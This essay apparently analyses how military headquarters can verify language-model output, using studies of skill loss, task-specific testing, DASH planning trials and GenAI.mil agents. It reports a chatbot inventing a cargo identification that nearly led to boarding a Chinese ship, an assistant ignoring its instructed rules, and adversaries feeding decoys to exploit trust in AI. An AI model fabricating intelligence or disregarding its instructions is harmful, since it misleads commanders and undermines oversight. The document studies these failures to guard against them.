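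The best-known evidence of skill loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors found at least one growth of this kind in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

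The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. It also can't distinguish a lost skill from a habit of waiting for the computer to point something out. But the doctors in the second period still did some procedures without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway, so occasional unaided work may not be enough. A doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out, so unaided practice probably needs cases with an answer key and somebody to go through the mistakes.

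Skills may also fade unevenly. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks. Staff work consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these, so the skills it requires may fade more easily than hand-flying.

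Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), randomised nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those who never had it, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A staff college could reasonably have students write several estimates unaided before they use a model for one.

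Unaided work can also make people better at supervising a machine. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy briefly gave volunteers back a monitoring task that automation had been doing. When the automation took over again, these volunteers caught more of its failures than people whose task had stayed automated throughout. The experiment used a simple simulation, and nobody knows whether writing a weekly estimate by hand would have the same effect on an officer.

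Occasional unaided practice adds little time. Suppose an estimate takes three hours by hand and 45 minutes with a model, including checking. An officer who writes one in ten by hand will average about 59 minutes per estimate, so the office keeps most of the time saved. An instructor still has to mark the estimates written by hand, and a busy headquarters will be tempted to cancel those exercises first.

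### The Chinese ship

A case from the 2026 war with Iran can help us consider where each method might have caught an error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, reported that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

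The account depends on sources CNN didn't name. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four sources described the move to intercept, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false", adding that it "almost started a war". Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, which makes them look better supported than they are. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately reply.

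| Reported step | What might have caught the error |
|---|---|
| An analyst at Special Operations Command asks a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest | Writing down first what the manifest lists and what such cargo is normally for |
| The chatbot combines public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentifies the cargo | Tracing the identification to a line in the manifest or an intercept, then asking a specialist |
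| The analyst uses AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | Keeping a source beside each claim while reformatting |
| The report goes to military officials | A reviewer asking the analyst for the evidence before release |
| Forces prepare to act, and officials examine the intelligence more closely | This check did find the error, shortly before the operation was due to begin |

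Tracing looks like the most promising method, since the central claim was about a physical object and the officials who finally examined the intelligence found the mistake. How easily the analyst could have found it depends on the cargo, which CNN couldn't identify. If the manifest listed ordinary machine parts, comparing it with the report would have been enough to reveal the mistake. If it listed a material with both civilian and nuclear uses, the analyst could have confirmed the name but would still have needed an expert to explain what it implied.

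Writing down an answer before asking the chatbot might have helped even if the analyst knew nothing about nuclear equipment. A note reading "I can't tell what this material is for" would have shown that the chatbot's identification was the one claim in the report that nobody in the office could vouch for. Regular unaided work on manifests might have made the analyst quicker to find the identification odd, but this is the most speculative remedy.

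The second use of AI may have made the error harder for others to catch. According to Ynet, it put the findings into a format that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Readers normally take a standard report to mean that an analyst has done certain work, but here some of that work had not been done. If the report had given a source for each claim, readers would at least have seen that the cargo's identification came from a chatbot.

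It's hard to judge how much accountability would have helped. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that there is no information about which checks the military applied before the report went out, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error. An analyst who expected a reviewer to ask for the evidence might have looked for it. But officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence community use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules governs how people must verify AI output before using it in operations. Veteran intelligence officials also described growing pressure to publish quickly and thought younger analysts might trust the tools too readily. The claim about younger analysts is an impression, and the cadets in the study by Kahn and colleagues, who were young but had been taught something about AI,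 were misled less often than the public.

One case can't show how often this happens. People learned of this error because somebody checked again in time, and an error that nobody checks for goes unreported. One of CNN's sources said such fabrications had occurred before in the intelligence community but didn't say how many.

### Facts and judgements

The ship's cargo was a matter of fact that somebody could in principle have checked by opening the containers. The analyst had to judge why a government would send such cargo and what it would do if American troops boarded the ship, because neither answer could be looked up. The same paper often contains both facts and judgements. Powell's request works as a classroom exercise in which trainees mark every sentence of a model's draft as one or the other before they check anything. They then look for the source of each fact. For each judgement,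 they list the evidence it depends on and at least one other explanation that fits that evidence.

If a draft predicts that the enemy will withdraw across a river within two days, an officer can check whether patrols saw fuel trucks and bridging equipment moving at night. If she finds that one of the sightings never happened, she has good reason to doubt the prediction. But even if every sighting is real, the enemy could be preparing to attack, and even the outcome won't settle whether the judgement was good.

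A proposed plan can also contain checkable errors. A convoy that averages 20 kilometres an hour needs six hours to cover 120 kilometres, so a plan that allows four will fail. An officer can also check the plan against the fuel available, the bridges on the route and the orders it is meant to follow. But experienced officers may disagree about whether it is better than another workable plan, and no document contains the answer.

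The methods that don't depend on tracing can still be used on judgements, but it is much harder to tell whether they help. Even methods designed for intelligence judgements have a modest record. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. The evidence that the technique reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. An officer who disagrees with a model about enemy intentions may therefore have no reliable way to choose between the two views. She can give the commander both, with the evidence for each, and tell him which one came from the model.

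## Limiting a language model to tested tasks

Checking a draft takes so long partly because the officer doesn't know where the model is likely to fail. Her headquarters can find this out by approving the model for one task at a time instead of treating it as a general adviser. Headquarters would define the task, keep one version of the model in use, test that version on headquarters' own material, tell users how often and in what ways it failed, and train them on those errors. The officer would then have, for that task, rough equivalents of the certificate, intended use, performance figure and failure catalogue that come with a narrow machine.

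### One task, step by step

Suppose a headquarters wants a language model to extract enemy unit locations from patrol reports. The headquarters first holds constant everything that could change the output: the model version, its standing instructions, any document search and the settings that control randomness.

It then defines the task, because "help with patrol reports" is too vague to test. A testable definition would have the tool read typed English reports of up to two pages and list every enemy unit the patrol saw, with its grid reference, the time of the sighting and the sentence that gives the location. The definition also excludes reading handwriting, deciding whether two patrols saw the same unit and predicting where a unit will go.

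For the test, the staff pick 50 old reports at random. Two officers separately list the locations in each report, and a third settles any differences to produce an answer key. Whoever writes the model's instructions must not see these reports, or the instructions may suit them better than other reports. A report counts as right only if the model lists every location correctly and adds none. The digits matter because the first three in a six-figure grid reference give the distance east in hundreds of metres, so writing 248 for 284 places a unit 3.6 kilometres too far west.

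Suppose the model gets 45 of the 50 reports right. Ten of the reports gave the patrol's own position as well as the enemy's, and the model confused the two in four of them. It made one mistake in the other 40. The headquarters can put this on a single page for users, with the model version and the date. An instructor can do much more with a count and a specific fault than with a general claim like the one CDAO made when it launched GenAI.mil, that links to Google Search "ensure outputs are reliable".

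This pattern is useful because an officer can see that a report contains two positions before she knows whether the model got it wrong. Checking only the ten reports with two positions would have caught four of the five failures. The staff noticed the pattern only after looking through the results, so they should confirm it on new reports. With only ten reports, the true failure rate for such reports could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

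The instructor can then train officers on the model's real output, mixing faulty lists with correct ones and recording how often trainees accept each kind. Five failures are too few for a course, but running the model on more reports with two positions should produce more.

### How much a small test proves

A score of 45 out of 50 is 90%, but another 50 reports would probably give a different score. A standard way to calculate the range of plausible accuracies is the Wilson interval:

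(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of cases the model got right, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Cases right | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

Testing four times as many cases makes the interval only about half as wide. If each of the two officers needs ten minutes per report to build the answer key, 50 reports take them about 17 hours in total and 500 take about 170. A small test can show that a tool is far from good enough, or reveal a common fault, but it can't distinguish a tool that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time.

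A perfect score can also mislead. If a model's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of no failures in 60 cases is about 4.6%, so a model that passes all 60 could still fail about one time in 20. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, the staff would need about 300 cases without a failure.

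These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Forty reports with five locations each contain 200 locations, but a confusing report may cause the model to get all five wrong. To adjust for this, the staff should divide the 200 by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of locations per report and r is the correlation between errors in the same report. With r at 0.3, the 200 locations are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. Running the same 50 reports ten times shows how much the model's answers vary, but the test still covers only 50 reports.

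The score also measures only whether the model copied the reports faithfully. War on the Rocks warns that an enemy could exploit trust in AI by feeding it decoy formations and false signals. If a patrol reports a decoy as a tank company, a model that lists the tank company passes the test even though no tanks are there.

### The planning trial at Nellis

In September 2025 a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base ran DASH 3, a trial of narrow planning tools, in Las Vegas. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account of the trial. Seven teams, six of them from industry, built software that proposed candidate plans, called courses of action, for a given problem. The best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for human planners, who typically took about 19 minutes.

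The Air Force rated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the raters, gives the number of plans or says whether the raters knew which plans came from software.

The number of plans matters because 97% is the best tool's score, not the average. If all seven tools produced valid plans 85% of the time and each submitted 20, the best would score about 95% on average through luck alone. With thousands of plans each, luck would have very little effect on the top score.

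Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trial, gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately given the human planners problems outside their normal training. The planners had an hour to solve them and worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One planner was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same background material of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

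The trial therefore can't show that software plans better than an experienced staff doing familiar work. It is better evidence for the narrowing proposal, because a tool did very well on a defined problem with clean data. But the Air Force tested the tool together with that preparation, so a headquarters that gave it raw spreadsheets couldn't rely on the 97%. The Air Force could measure the difference by running the tool on both kinds of data. Ohlund also said that none of the industry tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

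An earlier trial in the series, DASH 2, shows what instructors could learn from a narrow tool's mistakes. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that not all of the software's plans would work, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as the human planners. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At least two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations therefore had one cause, which an instructor could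 have taught planners to look for until the developers fixed it.

The Air Force has since run another trial. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers its findings on workload and buying software, but gives no new validity figure to compare with the 97%.

### Agents on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil users have already built narrower tools from the general model. In the spring of 2026 the platform added Agent Designer, which lets people without programming skills build an agent, a version of the model set up for a particular job. By mid-April they had built over 103,000 agents and used them 1.1 million times, according to an unnamed official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports or staff estimates. DefenseScoop (2026) reported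 that the CDAO had also begun releasing agents. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One, now puts the total at more than half a million.

An agent's builder follows one step of the proposal by giving it a task, but doesn't have to measure how well it performs before others use it. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* told staff that they could share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment". The official who spoke to Breaking Defense pointed to the agents' Impact Level 5 authorisation, which concerns information security. Another official, Robert Malpass, praised a team working on how to evaluate the reliability of AI workflows, but neither official gave an error rate for any agent.

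Testing every agent would be impractical, since at 17 hours each, the first 103,000 would occupy nearly 900 people for a year. The average agent had been used only about 11 times, while a popular one may be used thousands of times a week, so a central team could test the few that get most of the use and mark the rest as untested.

Some agents would be easy to test. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference that his team's Spot Report Agent had cut a reporting process for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, MeriTalk reported. A spot report is a short account of something observed, usually in a set format, so a tester can compare each entry with what the observer sent in. An instructor can't tell from the time saved how many of the reports were wrong.

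Army Cyber Command comes closer to the proposal. It gives agents particular roles, such as network analysis, and decides for each task whether an agent may act alone or a person must check the work. For now people check everything, and the command plans to give agents more autonomy as they prove reliable (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). The command also retrains agents that perform badly, so it would need to test them again afterwards.

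### A general model with a short list of uses

Medical companies have begun to sell narrow products built on general models. Aidoc, which makes software for radiologists, developed a general model for medical scans called CARE. In 2025 the FDA cleared a program based on CARE that flags suspected rib fractures on CT scans, and a later clearance covered a list of urgent findings in the abdomen. The maker of such a program normally tests it on past scans, radiologists decide what each scan shows, and the FDA reviews the results.

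A radiologist who uses such a product never works directly with the general model behind it. She can't ask about a shadow on the liver if that finding isn't on the product's list, and the maker needs more evidence before it can add a finding. As with the programs that look for strokes, she still has to learn what the software doesn't check. An officer using a GenAI.mil agent has the added problem that she is often still typing into a chat box that accepts any question.

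### Three questions for a commander

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives commanders three criteria for judging an AI system that supports military decisions. Applying them leads to very different judgments of an extraction tool and a forecasting tool.

| Criterion | Question | Extracting unit locations | Forecasting the enemy's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
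| Scope | Is it clear what people should and shouldn't use the system for? | Yes, if someone has defined the reports and the output | Hardly, because almost anything could affect the answer |
| Data | Do the data support the system's conclusions? | Each location should appear in a report | Past cases are few, and the enemy hides and deceives |
| Human interaction | Do users understand the output, and what can person and machine do together? | Users can compare each location with the quoted sentence | Users get persuasive reasons that may not be the real basis for the forecast |

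Probasco and colleagues' data criterion is difficult to apply to a commercial language model, because it concerns training data, which a headquarters usually can't inspect. Local testing is a partial substitute, as long as the tests resemble the work. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to spot flooded buildings from images of Houston and may do badly in Germany, where the landscape is different. Similarly, a tool that reads one brigade's reports well may misread another brigade's abbreviations.

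Under the third criterion, the headquarters should test its officers and the model together. Suppose the model gets 45 of 50 reports right. If officers correct four of the five failures but wrongly change two correct lists, the final score is 47. If they correct one and spoil three, the score is 43, which is worse than the model's score without their checking. Probasco and colleagues recommend that operators qualify through study and practice, with exams for systems involved in lethal decisions, and that commanders keep reassessing whole units.

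Testing a language model alone isn't enough, because a model that scores well may not help the people using it. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protected a simulated site from intruders and other threats. They worked both with and without an assistant built on OpenAI models. The assistant's suggestions were credible, but people did not handle threats measurably better or faster with it. They made little use of it, and it distracted them, especially when they were busy. With only ten people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

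### Keeping people within the task

An officer who starts with the tested task may move on to others. After the model has listed the enemy units correctly all week, she may ask it which one will attack first, although nobody has tested it on that question. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to use language models beyond their tested tasks, particularly when a product resembles a human companion and is presented as able to do everything from identifying units to planning attacks.

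Written limits don't fully control what a model does, just as they didn't stop doctors from prescribing drugs off-label. Price and colleagues found that their assistant sometimes ignored rules in its instructions. The models they used are now old, but a headquarters shouldn't assume that a model will follow an instruction such as "only extract locations." It would be safer to remove the chat box, so that the software accepts only a patrol report and returns only a table. If people need the chat box for other work, the headquarters can review a sample of requests each month to see how many fall outside the tested tasks.

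The reports can also change. If patrols adopt a new template or an allied unit starts sending translated reports, an officer can follow the rules exactly and still use the tool outside the tested conditions. The page for users should list the kinds of report in the test, and the staff should check a few new reports regularly.

### Breadth as the reason for buying

The Department of War deliberately bought a general-purpose tool. Its release on ChatGPT Mil, quoted by the Air Force Personnel Center, describes a product for "document-heavy unclassified work across the department", built to serve more than three million people. No testing programme could cover everything that so many people might ask. If the department allowed only tested tasks, many users would lose a tool they find useful, and some might turn to unapproved tools.

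But people often want narrow tools too, judging by the number of agents. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, told MeriTalk that GenAI.mil has succeeded partly because its agents are narrowly tailored and deal with common paperwork problems. Workday sells software for administrative work, so she has a commercial interest in this view, but the official's list of popular agents fits it.

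The department could keep the general-purpose model and tell users which tasks someone has tested. An officer could then concentrate on the known faults when using the model for those tasks, but she would have to check any other work as if she knew nothing about the model. This would save the most time on jobs that thousands of people do every week, and the least on unexpected requests, such as a question from a general in a corridor.

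### Scoring work that has no single answer

The hardest objection to answer is that much staff work has no answer key. Treatment decisions in medicine, where doctors weigh risks and patients' wishes, have the same problem. Medical researchers have used rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain and the marks for each.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 92 American doctors on up to five cases each. Five experts wrote a rubric for each case, revised it over several rounds, and allowed marks for any answer they considered reasonable. The researchers tried out the rubrics on ten people. Two graders then marked each case independently, without knowing whether an answer came from a doctor with GPT-4, a doctor without it or GPT-4 alone. They discussed any case on which their marks differed by more than 10%.

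The graders agreed on 82% of the cases. Their kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.80 overall but only 0.58 for one of the five cases, so a rubric that works for one problem may not work as well for another. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it 35.7%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but a headquarters could use the same method.

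An instructor who wants trainees to reject bad work would need a different rubric, because the graders gave credit for good points and took nothing off for bad ones. Suppose one estimate covers eight of ten important points but includes a false claim that a bridge can carry tanks, while another covers six and makes no false claims. The first scores higher, 8 to 6. If graders deduct three marks for a serious error, the second scores higher, 6 to 5. Without a penalty, a model can also gain marks by writing more, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain part of GPT-4's advantage.

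Graders can partly score plans against facts. Under US Army doctrine, staffs ask whether a course of action is suitable, feasible, acceptable, complete and distinguishable from the alternatives. Two graders should usually agree on whether a plan is feasible, but they may disagree about whether its risks are acceptable. From a single percentage for "viable and tactically valid" plans, like the one from Nellis, readers may not be able to tell which kind of question the raters were answering.

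Another approach is to run each plan through a wargame and score the result. Price and colleagues cite work by Goecks and Waytowich, who did this with plans written by language models. The scores are only as reliable as the simulation, and Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. A plan might win by exploiting something the simulated enemy does that a real enemy wouldn't.

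Even an imperfect rubric can be useful in class. An instructor could ask a panel of experienced officers to mark 30 model-written estimates, have trainees mark the same ones, and discuss the estimates where the two groups disagree most. Trainees would learn to notice what the officers notice, but would also adopt any mistaken beliefs the whole panel shares.
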